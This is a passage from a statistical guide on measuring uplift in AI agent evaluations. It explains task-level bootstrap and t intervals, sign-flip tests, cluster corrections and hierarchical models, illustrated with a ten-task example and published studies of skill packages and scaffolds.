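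In simulations with 200 inputs and five runs of each, Indeed found that the bootstrap interval contained the true accuracy in 95.2% of trials and the formula's interval in 94.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated, but Indeed prefers it because the same code works for quantities that have no convenient formula. In the ten-task example, the skill package cut the failure rate from 54% to 34%, a relative reduction of 37%. To get an interval for that reduction, the program keeps both pass rates for each task it draws and recalculates the reduction in every resample.

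A team can use *evalci*, a small Python library (Chandrahas, 2026), instead of writing its own code. The library reads a table with one row per scored run and can resample whole groups of rows, such as all the runs of one task. The safest input for calculating uplift is a table of task differences, with one row per task.

### Why the comparison pairs tasks and not runs

Because both arms face the same easy and hard tasks, their pass rates in the ten-task example have a correlation of 0.67. Subtracting one from the other removes what they share:

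variance of task differences = baseline variance + treatment variance − 2 × covariance

The two variances are 0.143 and 0.125, and the covariance is 0.089, so the variance of the differences is also 0.089. If the team treated the two arms as having attempted separate sets of ten tasks, the covariance term would drop out and the standard error would be 16.4 points instead of 9.4. Without pairing, the team would need three times as many tasks to reach the same precision.

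Individual runs of a task have no natural pairing across arms. Baseline run 1 and treatment run 1 of task C share only the task and the label, and the agent could have produced the same five results in any other order. Subtracting each baseline run from the treatment run with the same number would give 50 differences instead of ten, but they would depend on this arbitrary numbering.

Such pairs are arbitrary, and reordering the runs within each task changes the standard error without changing the data or the uplift. In the ten-task example, suppose a team pairs passes with passes as often as possible, then treats the 50 differences as independent. This gives a standard error of 6.4 points. If the team pairs passes with failures instead, the standard error is 9.0 points. A random order gives about 8 points on average.

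Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) pair by task for this reason in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*. They tested skill packages that a language model had written from records of earlier runs, and ran each task five times with a package. For many tasks they already had ten runs without one. Pairing by run would have left five of those ten baseline runs without a partner, but the average of ten runs can still be subtracted from the average of five.

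The table compares the standard errors in points. The right-hand column assumes 20 runs per arm and the same variances.

| Unit of analysis | 5 runs per arm | 20 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Task differences | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Arbitrary pairs of runs, treated as independent | about 8 | about 4 |
| All runs pooled into two independent samples | 9.7 | 4.9 |

With five runs, pooling comes close to the correct interval only because its two mistakes, described earlier, nearly cancel. With 20 runs, both run-level methods give intervals that are much too narrow. A team that paired runs would report an interval of about ±8 points when the correct one is ±13, and each additional run would widen the gap.

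Taking a majority vote over each task's runs causes a different problem. In the ten-task example, the baseline agent passes at least three of its five runs on four tasks, and the treatment agent does so on seven, so the uplift would be +30 points instead of +20. That figure is right for a product that runs the agent five times and can take the majority result, but not for one that runs it once.

### Comparing more than two arms

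When an evaluation compares several versions of a change with one baseline, the program should draw the tasks once per resample and use the same draw for every arm. That way, a resample with many easy tasks is easy for all the arms.

Kang and colleagues did this with 50,000 resamples when they compared six kinds of package on 514 customer- and employee-support tasks. They made one kind from a mix of successful and failed runs with the outcomes marked, and another from the same runs with the outcomes hidden. When the packages were step-by-step plans, the first kind had an uplift of 3.8 points (95% interval 1.5 to 6.1) and the second 1.0 (−1.2 to 3.1). The direct comparison, averaged over the step-by-step plans and another form of package, favours the marked outcomes by 3.1 points (1.4 to 4.7), even though the two separate intervals for the plans overlap.

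The direct interval is narrower because the baseline runs drop out of the comparison, taking their noise with them. It also draws on twice as many runs, since it covers two forms of package. Two arms can therefore differ clearly even when their separate intervals against the baseline overlap. (The instructions for writing the packages also changed between the two kinds, so the difference may not come from the marked outcomes alone.)

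The 514 tasks come from five business domains with about 100 tasks each. Intervals are much wider for single domains than for the full set. The step-by-step packages with marked outcomes gained 7.3 points in IT support for an online bank, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.4, and 0.7 points at a consulting firm's helpdesk, with an interval from −3.3 to 4.8. Even 100 tasks with five runs per arm leave an uncertainty of 4 to 6 points either way.

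For direct comparisons across all the domains, Kang and colleagues resampled tasks separately within each domain and weighted the domains equally. Every resample then has the same mix of domains, so the interval applies to new tasks in these five domains but not to tasks in a sixth. They also point out that the intervals treat the packages as fixed. The model that wrote the packages might produce better or worse ones on another attempt, and resampling tasks does not measure how much that would change the results. To measure it, they would have to generate several packages from the same records.

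In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with five models and three attempts per question. He also kept each question's attempts together when resampling and used the same 5,000 draws for all three scaffolds. On the 86 Level 2 questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

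Starace notes that the interval for GPT-5.5 narrowly excludes zero. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the gap between the highest and lowest score can never be negative. Three identical scaffolds would nearly always show some gap, and so would most of their resamples. An interval for the difference between two scaffolds chosen in advance does not have this problem, and Starace also reports those differences.

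His results also show how much an interval depends on decisions the analyst makes before resampling. A software fault stopped some runs with Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures gave Claude Opus 4.7 a gap of 14 points at Level 2, and leaving them out gave 28. At Level 1, leaving them out shrank the gap from 13 points to 3. The bootstrap resamples whichever scores the analyst supplies, so neither interval reflects the uncertainty about how to treat the stopped runs.

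### Whether to resample the runs as well

Some analysts add a second stage. After drawing a task, the program also draws five of its baseline runs and five of its treatment runs with replacement. This adds most of the run noise a second time, because the task differences already include the variation between repeated runs of the agent. In the ten-task example, the variance of the task differences is 0.089, of which about 0.058 is run noise, and resampling tasks alone reproduces the full variance.

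In the example, the second stage raises the bootstrap standard error from 8.9 points to 11.2. The interval would then run from about −2 to +42, so the double counting alone would make a statistically significant gain nonsignificant.

Indeed ran simulations to measure how five schemes affected the intervals. The simulated model assigned one of four labels to each input and had a true accuracy of 70%. Indeed repeated each 200-input evaluation 2,000 times to see how often a 95% interval contained the true accuracy. The schemes below used five runs per input, except the one in the top row.

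| What the program resamples | Intervals containing the true accuracy | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with a single run each | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Inputs, each with all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Inputs, then runs within each input | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Inputs, then one of the five runs | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Inputs, after a majority vote over the five runs | 0.0% | 8.9 |

Drawing whole inputs with all their runs gave the narrowest intervals and coverage closest to 95%. Adding the second stage made the intervals 31% wider. Drawing one run per input gave intervals as wide as if Indeed had collected only one run per input instead of five. The majority vote failed because it measures the accuracy of the vote, not of a single run. If a model is right 70% of the time, the majority vote of three runs is right about 78% of the time, and the gap grows with more runs.

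These simulations somewhat exaggerate the harm done by the second stage. The model Indeed chose had barely correlated runs of the same input, with an ICC of about 0.025, so nearly all the variance was run noise. As the ICC approaches 1, the schemes that resample inputs, with or without their runs, converge. The simulations also measured the accuracy of one model, not an uplift, and never used fewer than 100 inputs. But the double counting follows from the arithmetic, and the 26% increase in the ten-task example is not much smaller than the increase in the simulations.

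For the fixed-task question, the team should resample the runs and keep the tasks fixed. Each resample contains all ten tasks once, with five runs for each task drawn with replacement from each arm. In the example, this gives a standard error of 6.8 points, compared with the 7.6 calculated earlier from the run noise. The resampled estimate is too small because five runs drawn from the same five vary less than five new ones would. Multiplying it by √(*K* / (*K* − 1)), here √(5/4), corrects this.

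The distinction affects how to interpret the results of Zeng, Huo and colleagues (2026) in *Group of Skills*. Their method, GoSkills, chooses skill packages from a large library and tells the agent where to start and what to check. They compared it with an earlier method, Graph of Skills, running GPT-5.4 three times on each of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. They averaged the three runs of each task, then resampled the tasks 10,000 times. GoSkills scored 3.7 points higher, with an interval from −2.6 to +10.4.

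An average of three runs still contains run noise, so the interval from resampling tasks already includes the variation between runs and does not need to be widened. Zeng and colleagues say instead that the interval reflects only the resampling of tasks.

Across three repeats of the whole benchmark, each method's score had a standard deviation of about 2 points, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the difference on these 87 tasks. The bootstrap interval implies a standard error of 3.3 points for new tasks. Variation between runs would therefore account for about a quarter of the variance, and the rest would come from GoSkills helping on some tasks and hurting on others. GoSkills scored higher on 19 tasks, lower on 11 and the same on 57. Standard deviations from three repeats are very imprecise, so the true share could be quite different.

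GoSkills had the highest average score on every benchmark and with every model that Zeng and colleagues tried, but this comparison doesn't establish whether it beats Graph of Skills on new tasks. The comparison's standard error is 3.3 points, so it could reliably detect only a gain of about 9 points or more. The same 87 tasks are enough to show that GoSkills improves on an agent with no skills, with a gain of 14.1 points (interval 6.9 to 21.6).

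### Resampling families or whole skills

If tasks come in families, the program should draw whole families, including all their tasks and runs. If B, D and F come from one template, the ten-task example has eight families. A program that draws eight at random with replacement will miss that template in about a third of the resamples, and the uplift in those averages only +3. In others, the template appears two or three times and the uplift rises above +30. The interval runs from a few points below zero to about +41 because the result depends heavily on whether that one template is in the sample.

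Drawing families and then drawing tasks within them would also count variation twice, because the family totals already include the variation among tasks in a family, just as the task differences already include the run noise.

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit matters in a large evaluation. The NVIDIA team tested 58 skill packages from real software projects with four scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. The agents attempted each package's own test cases with and without the package. The average gain across the 947 paired cases was 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1.

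| Unit | Number of units | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 947 | 0.197 to 0.230 |
| Skill package | 58 | 0.190 to 0.235 |
| Package and scaffold together | 177 | 0.188 to 0.239 |

Cases for the same package resemble each other, because a good package helps with most of its cases. Treating all 947 cases as independent therefore gives an interval that is too narrow for a claim about packages in general. Resampling whole packages makes the interval 35% wider. The gain is so large that every interval is still far from zero, and Kevin and colleagues present the wider ones as a check on their main interval. If the average gain were 0.02 with the same spread, the interval that treats cases as independent would exclude zero, but the one from resampling packages would include it.

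The interval is widest when the unit is a package tested with one scaffold, even though there are three times as many of these units as packages. This is probably because the gain depended strongly on the scaffold, ranging from 0.09 with Terminus-2 to 0.36 with OpenCode. Most packages ran with several scaffolds, so drawing whole packages keeps the mix of scaffolds fairly stable, while drawing package-scaffold pairs separately lets it vary. The interval by package suits a claim about new packages run with the same four scaffolds. None of the three intervals supports a claim about other scaffolds, because the independent unit would then be the scaffold, and there are only four.

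The gain of 0.213 is also in a score that averages six measures, not in the pass rate. One of those measures gives credit for opening the right skill package, which the baseline agent cannot do because it does not have the package. The gain was 0.180 when measured only by the accuracy of the final answer and whether the agent reached its goal. This is closer to the uplift a team would want to know, but Kevin and colleagues do not give an interval for it by package.

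### A comparison that should find nothing

Before trusting an uplift, a team can run the whole procedure on two batches of the same baseline. The true uplift is zero, so a clear difference means something other than the change is affecting the scores. For example, the provider may have updated the model, or one batch may have run with less memory or a different version of the grader.

Kaplan runs such a null test before he looks for changes in a retrained model. Two independent samples of answers from the unchanged model showed no difference, as they should.

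In the ten-task example, the check would require five more baseline runs on each task. No task has a true difference, so the only variation is run noise, and the standard error is √(2 × 0.15 / (5 × 10)), or 7.7 points. A gap anywhere within ±15 points could easily come from noise alone. The check can catch a serious fault, such as a broken container in one arm, but it would easily miss a shift of 5 points. With 20 runs per task in each batch, the range shrinks to about ±8 points.

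To detect a change in the model service, the team should collect the second batch of baseline runs alongside the treatment runs. Randomly splitting existing baseline runs into two halves requires no new runs and is a good test of the analysis code. But it can't detect such a change, because both halves come from the same period and set-up and would be affected equally.

Kang and colleagues warn that a hosted model can change between dates. In their pilot on 24 of the consulting tasks, the agent without any package passed 25.8% of new attempts, compared with 33.8% of earlier attempts on the same tasks. This 8-point gap is larger than the uplift of any of their packages in any domain. In three of the five domains, they compared new treatment runs with earlier baseline runs.

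Chance could explain some or all of the gap. If the pilot had five new and ten earlier runs per task, as in most of the main study, run noise would give the difference a standard error of up to 5 points. That error would be smaller if the tasks varied much in difficulty, as they usually do. Depending on its size, the gap could be anything from unremarkable to worrying. The task bootstrap would not settle the question, because a shift that affects every treatment run moves all the resampled uplifts by the same amount. For the other two domains, Kang and colleagues collected new baseline runs.

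If the two batches clearly differ, the team should look for the cause and repeat the affected runs. Subtracting the gap from the measured uplift is a poor substitute, because the gap has its own sampling error and its cause may have affected the treatment runs differently.

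## Intervals and tests when there are only a few tasks

In the ten-task example, the task bootstrap gave an interval from +4 to +38 points, which excludes zero. With so few tasks, both that interval and the one from the normal formula are too narrow. An interval that accounts for the small sample includes zero, so the evidence that the skill package helps on new tasks is weaker than it first appeared.

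### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

The normal interval's multiplier of 1.96 is right if the analyst knows the standard error, but here the analyst estimated it, at 9.4 points, from ten task differences. Another ten tasks might give an estimate of 6 points or 13. Samples that happen to show too little variation give short intervals, which miss the true uplift too often.

The *t interval* allows for this by using a larger multiplier from the *t* distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of tasks minus one. The multiplier is 2.78 for 5 tasks, 2.26 for 10 and 2.02 for 40. In the ten-task example, the interval runs from −1.3 to +41.3 points.

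The table gives the share of 95% intervals that would contain the true uplift if task differences followed a normal distribution. The bootstrap figures are approximate.

| Tasks | Normal interval | Percentile bootstrap | *t* interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 85% | 95% |
| 10 | 92% | 90% | 95% |
| 20 | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| 40 | 94% | 94% | 95% |

The bootstrap gives a slightly smaller standard error than the formula. It also draws only tasks that the team has already run, so its interval cannot extend beyond the smallest and largest observed differences. If task differences are spread symmetrically around the true uplift, each has an even chance of falling above it, so all *N* fall on the same side with probability 2 / 2^*N*. With three tasks, even the widest possible bootstrap interval therefore misses the true uplift 25% of the time.

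Real task differences can be far from normally distributed. Suppose a package makes the agent always pass one task in ten that it used to always fail, and has no effect on the rest, which the agent always passes or always fails. The true uplift is 10 percentage points, but 35% of samples of ten tasks contain none of the tasks that benefit. All ten differences are then zero, so the normal and bootstrap intervals run from 0 to 0. The *t* interval does too, because its larger multiplier is applied to an estimated spread of zero.

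### Simulations with 3 to 100 questions

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly the usual intervals fail on small benchmarks. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal interval when an average contains many independent observations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each, they simulated 200 sets of pass-or-fail answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 data sets in all. Then they counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

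Normal and bootstrap intervals both contained it too rarely. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals succeeded only 92.5% of the time.

Many of the failures come from zero-width intervals, which both methods produce when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. In this design, every number of correct answers is equally likely, so a fraction 2 / (*N* + 1) of the data sets produce zero-width intervals. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 50% with 3 questions or 82% with 10. Bowyer and colleagues also found zero-width intervals among published results on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

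The *Wilson interval* avoids this by including every true pass rate that is compatible with the observed one:

|observed rate − true rate| ≤ 1.96 × √(true rate × (1 − true rate) / *N*)

The standard error here is calculated from each possible true rate, not the observed rate, so it does not fall to zero when the agent passes every task. If an agent passes 10 tasks out of 10, with one run each, the Wilson interval is 72% to 100%. The simplest Bayesian interval assumes that all pass rates are equally likely before seeing the data (the *prior*). Updating this prior with the data gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures, and the middle 95% of that distribution is 72% to 99.8%. Both methods had close to the right coverage at every size in the simulations. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.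 In this example it is 69% to 100%.

The main simulations favour the Bayesian interval because they draw the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that it uses as its prior, which guarantees that its average coverage is correct. Bowyer and colleagues also tried true accuracies clustered around high, low or middle values. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good results are independent evidence against the normal interval.

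Repeated runs are more like their second set of simulations, in which questions came in clusters of similar difficulty. Normal intervals failed there even with standard errors that allowed for the clusters. The Wilson interval also failed, since it assumes independent answers. Only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each cluster had the right coverage. In the ten-task example, a Wilson interval for the 23 passes in 50 baseline runs would be 33% to 60%, about half as wide as the *t* interval of 19% to 73% from the ten task pass rates.

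They also simulated two models answering the same questions once each. In small samples, only the Bayesian intervals for the difference in accuracy had adequate coverage. But when the two true accuracies were equal, the paired normal interval did about as well. The normal interval's poor coverage therefore affects estimates of the size of a gain more than the risk of finding a gain that doesn't exist. Their recommended method for this case takes one pass-or-fail result per question from each model, so a team with five runs per task would need to extend it.

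Bowyer and colleagues found that, in a comparison of two models on separate questions, *t* intervals had better coverage than normal ones but were more than 100 points wide in the smallest samples. They dismiss *t* intervals as too wide to be useful, but that width fairly reflects how little information three pass-or-fail answers provide. With three tasks and the same spread as in the ten-task example, a *t* interval would extend 74 points either side of the estimate. With ten tasks, each averaged over several runs, the *t* interval is only 15% wider than the normal one.

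### Six analyses of the ten-task example

| Method | 95% interval (points) | p-value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | +1.5 to +38.5 | 0.03 | New tasks |
| Percentile bootstrap | +4 to +38 | – | New tasks |
| BCa bootstrap | about +4 to +40 | – | New tasks |
| *t* interval, 9 degrees of freedom | −1.3 to +41.3 | 0.06 | New tasks |
| Sign-flip test on task differences | 0 to +40 | 0.125 | New tasks |
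| Shuffling arm labels within each task | – | about 0.025 | These tasks |

The *BCa interval* (bias-corrected and accelerated) uses the same resamples as the percentile interval but takes its endpoints from different percentiles. The corrections depend on the share of resampled uplifts that fall below the estimate and on how skewed the data are, which the program measures by leaving out each task in turn. In the example, the corrected percentiles are roughly the 3.3rd and 98.2nd instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th, though the exact endpoints depend on how the software handles ties. BCa helps with a lopsided distribution, but it does not make up for having only ten tasks.

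The *sign-flip test* treats each task difference as a unit. If the package has no effect, the two arms are interchangeable, so task B's +60 could equally have been −60. Four of the ten differences are zero, so flipping them changes nothing. The other six are three of +60, two of +20 and one of −20, which add up to +200. Their signs can be combined in 2^6 = 64 ways. One combination gives +240 and three give +200, so four give a total of at least +200. Another four give −200 or lower, so the two-sided p-value is 8/64, or 0.125.

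A package could have no average effect on new tasks but still change the results on many of them. The sign-flip test is then valid only if gains and losses of the same size are equally likely. A package that causes many small losses and a few very large gains would break this assumption. The interval in the table comes from repeating the test for other values of the uplift and keeping those with a p-value above 0.05.

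The last method shuffles individual runs. For each task, it pools the results of all ten runs, deals five at random to each arm and counts the passes in the treatment arm. The agent passed 56 of the 100 runs, so the treatment arm gets 28 passes on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. In the real data it got 33. With the usual continuity correction, that is (5 − 0.5) / 2.0 = 2.2 standard deviations above the average, for a p-value of about 0.025. An exact count of all possible deals gives 0.023.

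This low p-value is evidence against the claim that the package has no effect on any of these ten tasks, but it is not evidence of an average gain on new tasks. Suppose a package helps half of all tasks and harms the other half by the same amount. A sample of ten might by chance contain seven tasks it helps, and with enough runs the shuffling test would then almost certainly find a significant gain. The gain would be real for those ten tasks on average, but it would be a false positive for tasks in general because the average effect across all tasks is zero.

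With all six results available, a team could report p = 0.025 if it likes the package or p = 0.125 if it doesn't. As with the threshold, choosing the method after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely, so the stated error rates no longer hold. The right method depends on the question and the number of tasks, both of which the team knows before the first run. Under the written plan, the ten-task example uses the *t* interval, so the gain is not statistically significant.

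### The smallest p-value a sign-flip test can reach

If all *m* non-zero differences point the same way, only two sign combinations are as extreme as the observed one: all positive and all negative. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

2 / 2^*m*

| Non-zero task differences | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
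| 10 | 0.002 |

At least six tasks must change for the result to be significant at the 5% level, however large the changes are. If the agent had also passed task J in every treatment run, the ten-task example would have five gains, no losses and an uplift of +22, but its p-value would still be 0.063. Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails in both arms do not affect this test, so a team should count only the tasks whose results could plausibly change.

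Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, ran into this limit with training runs instead of tasks. He trained small image and text classifiers with and without minor changes, using three random seeds for each comparison. He allowed a claim of improvement only if the BCa interval lay above zero and a sign-flip p-value was below 0.05. For one change to a news classifier, the gain was 1.03 points and the BCa interval was 0.76 to 1.20, but the p-value was 0.24. (The exact minimum is 0.25, and Du's figure comes from random sign flips.)

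With three seeds, the rule can't declare a gain significant whatever the data, so its verdicts are uninformative about these particular gains. Du notes that it never did so and presents the rule as deliberately cautious. He also expects it to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, although five can't bring the p-value below 0.063. The BCa intervals are not cautious enough. With three values, their coverage is at most about 75% if the differences are symmetric, so an interval that excludes zero is also weak evidence.

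### Corrections for few clusters

Economists have a similar problem when they study people within a few states or schools, which they call clusters. In an agent evaluation, the cluster is the task or the family of tasks. The economists' best-known remedy is the *wild cluster bootstrap*, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed in 2008. It keeps every cluster in every simulated data set. The usual version first fits the model with the effect set to zero, then creates each simulated data set by multiplying all the residuals in a cluster by the same sign, +1 or −1, chosen at random for each cluster. It repeats this many times and checks how often the simulated effect is as extreme as the effect estimated from the real data.

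For a plain average of task differences, setting the effect to zero makes the residuals equal to the differences themselves. The method then flips their signs, so it is the same as the sign-flip test and gives the same p-value of 0.125. *Randomization Inference* (2024) describes how theorists use this connection to study the method with a small, fixed number of clusters. They generally need rather restrictive conditions on how similar the clusters' explanatory variables are. An average of task differences has no explanatory variables, so the main remaining assumption is symmetry.

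If differences are symmetric and never tied, the method's coverage can be calculated exactly. With 5 tasks, a 5% test can't rule out any value, so its interval is unbounded. With 10 tasks, the coverage is 95.1%, and with 20 or 40 it is almost exactly 95%. A later variant, intended for twelve or fewer clusters, draws from six multipliers instead of two, which produces finer p-values but loses the exact guarantee.

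A test's error rate is harder to predict in more complicated comparisons. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) explains that when only a few clusters receive the treatment, most methods give far too many false positives, while the wild cluster bootstrap gives too few. With one treated cluster, the bootstrap may almost never reject the null hypothesis. A team avoids this problem by running both arms on every task.

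Another correction, the *jackknife*, recalculates the estimate with each cluster left out in turn and bases the standard error on how much the estimate changes. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tests it in simulations with 12 to 84 clusters. According to the paper, theoretical work also suggests that jackknife standard errors are generally more reliable and more conservative than the usual ones.

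For ten separate tasks with equal weight, the jackknife gives the same standard error as the ordinary formula, 9.4 points. The two can differ when families vary in size. If B, D and F come from one template, the usual standard error is 14.2 points and the jackknife gives 17.1, because leaving out that family reduces the uplift from +20 to +3. With eight families, the *t* interval based on the jackknife runs from about −20 to +60. Flipping the signs of whole families gives a p-value of 0.5.

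### When the interval and the test disagree

Two reasonable methods can disagree about significance even with 40 tasks. In *The Organization of Inference*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested whether coding agents do better when they plan first. In one comparison, the planning stage could look through the code but not see the issue the agent had to fix. They ran each of two models on 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, three times per task in each arm, with a budget of 24,000 tokens per run.

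Agents that started work directly succeeded in 143 of 240 runs, and those with the planning stage succeeded in 123 of 240, which is 8.3 percentage points lower. The 95% interval from the task bootstrap was −15.8 to −0.8, which excludes zero, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.056.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the bootstrap and the sign-flip test use different reference distributions, and a rough calculation accounts for most of the gap between their results. The width of the bootstrap interval implies a standard error of about 3.8 points, which would give a p-value of 0.03. The bootstrap measures spread around the observed loss, while the sign-flip test measures it around zero, so the loss adds to the spread and raises the standard error to about 4.05 points and the p-value to 0.04. The test also counts ties as extreme, and ties are common because the totals can change only in steps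 of two successes. Allowing for this brings the p-value to about 0.05. Random error in the test does not explain the gap, since Zhang and colleagues used 200,000 sets of sign flips.

A *t* interval with the same standard error would run from about −16 to −0.5 and barely exclude zero. P-values of 0.04 and 0.056 are nearly equally strong evidence. Zhang and colleagues report both results and call the comparison "sensitive to the inference procedure". In their protocol, they had chosen a regression with standard errors clustered by task as the main analysis for this experiment, but they report no p-value from it for this comparison.

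The methods agree when the effect is larger. With a budget of 12,000 tokens, planning without seeing the issue lowered performance by 23.3 points (interval 15.4 to 30.4), with a sign-flip p-value of 0.00001. The paper's main result is that the larger budget reduced this loss by 15.0 points (4.2 to 25.8), with p-values of 0.008 from the regression and 0.013 from sign-flipping.

Whether the unit of analysis is the task or the repository could matter more in this study than the choice of method. The 40 tasks come from five code repositories, and 35 of them are from Django. A claim about other repositories would rest on only five clusters, so a two-sided sign-flip test could not give a p-value below 0.05, however the agents performed.

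### Which method suits how many tasks

If tasks come in families and the claim is about new families, the numbers below refer to families. The boundaries between rows are rough. If only a few tasks in a set change, the set belongs in a higher row than the one for its size.

| Evaluation | Suitable method | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task | Fisher's exact test on its runs | One task gives no information about variation between tasks |
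| 2 to 5 tasks | List every task difference; add a *t* interval if the decision needs one | A sign-flip test can't reach 0.05, and nobody can check the shape of the distribution |
| 6 to 20 tasks | *t* interval, with a sign-flip test as a planned check | Normal and percentile-bootstrap intervals are too narrow |
| 20 to 50 tasks | *t* interval; BCa if the differences are clearly lopsided | The multiplier matters less, but a few extreme tasks can still distort the interval |
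| More than 50 tasks | *t* interval or task bootstrap | The methods nearly agree unless only a few tasks change |
| Families of very unequal size | Jackknife standard error with a *t* multiplier | One large family can dominate the estimate |
| Pass rate of one arm, one run per task | Wilson or Bayesian interval | Both work when the agent passes or fails everything |
| Any number of tasks, fixed-task question | Shuffle arm labels within each task | Only run noise matters, but the result applies to these tasks alone |

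## Hierarchical models of tasks and runs

A *t* interval reduces each task to one number, its task difference. A *hierarchical model* uses the counts of passes and describes variation between runs separately from variation between tasks. For pass-or-fail data, statisticians call it a *generalized linear mixed model*, or GLMM. One fit can estimate the average uplift, the uplift on each task and how much the tasks differ. But both methods use the same 100 runs in the ten-task example, so any extra precision has to come from the model's assumptions.

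### The model term by term

For task *t* in one arm, with *K* runs, the model is

passes ~ Binomial(*K*, pass rate)

log-odds of the pass rate = α + *u*ₜ + arm × (β + *v*ₜ)

*u*ₜ ~ Normal(0, σᵤ) and *v*ₜ ~ Normal(0, σᵥ)

The first line treats each run as a toss of a biased coin, with a separate coin for each combination of task and arm. The log-odds of a pass rate *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, 1 at 73%, 2 at 88% and about 3 at 95%. Adding effects on the log-odds scale keeps every pass rate between 0% and 100%. The variable "arm" is 0 for the baseline and 1 for the treatment.

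| Term | Meaning | A possible prior |
|---|---|---|
| α | Baseline log-odds on a task of average difficulty | Normal(0, 1.5) |
| *u*ₜ | How much easier or harder task *t* is | Set by σᵤ |
| σᵤ | Spread of difficulty between tasks | Half-normal, scale 2 |
| β | Treatment effect on a typical task | Normal(0, 2) |
| *v*ₜ | How much more or less the treatment helps on task *t* | Set by σᵥ |
| σᵥ | Spread of the treatment effect between tasks | Half-normal, scale 1 |

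The third line of the GLMM assumes that difficulty and the treatment effect are each normally distributed. This is a stronger assumption than the one in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026), which derives the variance of an average pass rate from binomial runs within tasks and assumes only that pass rates across tasks have a mean and a variance.

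A Bayesian fit needs a prior for α, β and the two spreads. A half-normal prior is the positive half of a bell curve, with about two thirds of its weight below its scale. The priors in the table are *weakly informative*, which means they make absurd values unlikely but still allow a wide range. A prior that looks vaguer can be worse. For example, Normal(0, 10) for α puts 77% of its weight on pass rates below 5% or above 95%. A *prior predictive check*, which simulates data from the priors before the analyst looks at any results, would reveal this. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework and software package developed at AISI for fitting such models, recommends the check.

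The software draws thousands of sets of parameter values, in proportion to how well each set agrees with the data and the priors. Together these draws form the *posterior distribution*.

### From log-odds back to percentage points

With an average log-odds of −0.3, a spread between tasks of 2.3 and a treatment effect of 1.5, the model roughly reproduces the pass rates of 46% and 66% in the ten-task example. On a task of average difficulty, the pass rate rises from 43% to 77%, or 34 points. The same effect raises a 5% pass rate by 14 points and a 95% pass rate by only 4. The uplift averaged over all tasks is 20 points, so a team that calculated the uplift from a task of average difficulty alone would overstate it by 14 points.

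The correct conversion averages over tasks:

1. Take one posterior draw of α, β, σᵤ and σᵥ.
2. Simulate a few thousand new tasks from those values and calculate both pass rates for each.
3. Average the differences, which gives one plausible uplift.
4. Repeat for every draw and report the middle 95% of the results.

For the fixed-task question, step 2 uses the fitted effects of tasks A to J instead of simulated tasks.

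### Why the treatment effect has to vary by task

Some analysts include *u*ₜ but leave out *v*ₜ, which assumes that the package has the same log-odds effect on every task. The uplift in points still varies, with a standard deviation of about 12 points in the example, because tasks near 0% or 100% have less room to change, but it has the same direction on every task. Every run then counts as evidence about one number, β, so the uncertainty in β shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, even with only ten tasks.

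Suppose a package has no average effect on new tasks, but its effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 18 points, as estimated in the ten-task example. By a rough calculation in percentage points, an analysis that accounts only for run noise would have a false-positive rate of 11% instead of 5% with ten tasks and 5 runs per arm. The rate would rise to 27% with 20 runs per arm and 57% with 100.

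A team can also drop *v*ₜ from the model by accident, because fitting without priors may give a best estimate of exactly zero for σᵥ. Even if the true σᵥ is 18 points, this would happen in about a quarter of evaluations like the ten-task one. A prior on σᵥ avoids this because the posterior includes a range of values instead of only the best one.

### Partial pooling

The model can also improve the estimates for single tasks. A difference of +60 on task B comes from ten runs and probably owes something to luck. The team could take it at face value, or it could ignore the differences between tasks and give every task the average of +20. *Partial pooling* takes a weighted average of the two. If run noise is the same on every task, the weight on a task's own result is

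shrinkage factor = variation of uplift between tasks / (variation between tasks + run noise / *K*)

or 0.031 / 0.089 = 0.35. Task B is 40 points above the average, so its pooled estimate is 20 + 0.35 × 40, or +34.

| Tasks | Observed difference | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| B, D, F | +60 | +34 |
| G, H | +20 | +20 |
| A, C, E, I | 0 | +13 |
| J | −20 | +6 |

After pooling, the package no longer appears to harm task J. The pooled estimate has a standard error of about 15 points, compared with 24 for the observed difference alone, but that is still large enough for harm to be quite possible. The average over the ten tasks is still +20, because pooling only moves the individual task estimates closer together.

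The factor of 0.35 is uncertain. The interval given earlier for the variance of task differences, 0.04 to 0.30, allows factors from 0 to about 0.8, which would put the estimate for task B between +20 and +52.

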